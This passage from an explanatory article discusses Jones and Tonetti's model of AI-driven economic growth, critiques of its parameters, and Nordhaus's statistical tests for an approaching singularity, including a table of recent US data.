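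Even so, history gives some reason to expect delays. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones notes that electricity and computers took decades to raise output, partly because firms had to redesign factories and change how they organized work. AI could help plan such changes, but it can't make a company's managers, customers and regulators accept them.

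### Does the old σ still apply?

Jones and Tonetti already assume that machines are perfect substitutes for people within every task they can do. This weakens the objection that their σ comes from the wrong era, since critics who raise it often have in mind that AI will be a much closer substitute for a worker than a loom or a spreadsheet was. Their σ describes whether more of one task makes up for less of another, for example whether better engine design makes up for missing wheels. Better AI changes how many tasks machines can do but doesn't change σ, so this disagreement is again mostly about θ.

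Coey argues more persuasively that other supposedly fixed numbers might change. AI could lower β, as Aghion and colleagues also suggested, or raise λ by helping scientists choose better experiments. It could also make people better at the tasks they keep. In both calibrations, Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI assistance raised that rate to 2%, their shortcut would put Φ for private business at about 1.5.

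Coey also notes that the model has only one kind of idea, so better AI can't speed up AI research in particular. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model, most of the push toward explosive growth comes from chips, where r is about 5. Jones and Tonetti's single r of one third is therefore a second reason growth is slow in their model, and it would slow growth even if σ were 1.

Some factors the model omits would slow growth further. Jones told McDowell's interviewer that people are the only weak links in the current model, but that land and natural resources could be too. Bayesian Investor agrees that energy and similar limits would matter after 2030. Both expect growth to explode or become very fast once people stop being the bottleneck, but they disagree by several decades about when that will happen.

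### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to check for an approaching singularity without forecasting AI. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing can produce a singularity only if computers readily substitute for other inputs. If they do, economic statistics should show capital receiving a growing share of income, computers making up a growing share of capital, and productivity growth speeding up before the singularity arrives. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

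The figures that Jones and Tonetti collected give a mixed picture:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent US data |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 |
| Computers earn a growing share of income | No: from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% |
| Growth speeds up | No: income per person has stayed close to its 2% trend |

The measure in the second row is similar, but not identical, to Nordhaus's test. Even the one positive sign, the rise in capital's share, is weak. At its 2000–2023 pace, the share would take about 150 years to reach 100%, and the rise may have other causes, such as companies gaining more power over prices.

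The negative signs are weak evidence too. The figures on computers' income come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the fast calibration can explode while capital's share of income stays near 36%, so an economy could fail the capital-share test right up to the singularity. The automation rate θ is a more direct warning sign, because growth accelerates in their baseline when θ rises. By ChatGPT's estimate, θ for private business has slowed slightly since 2000.
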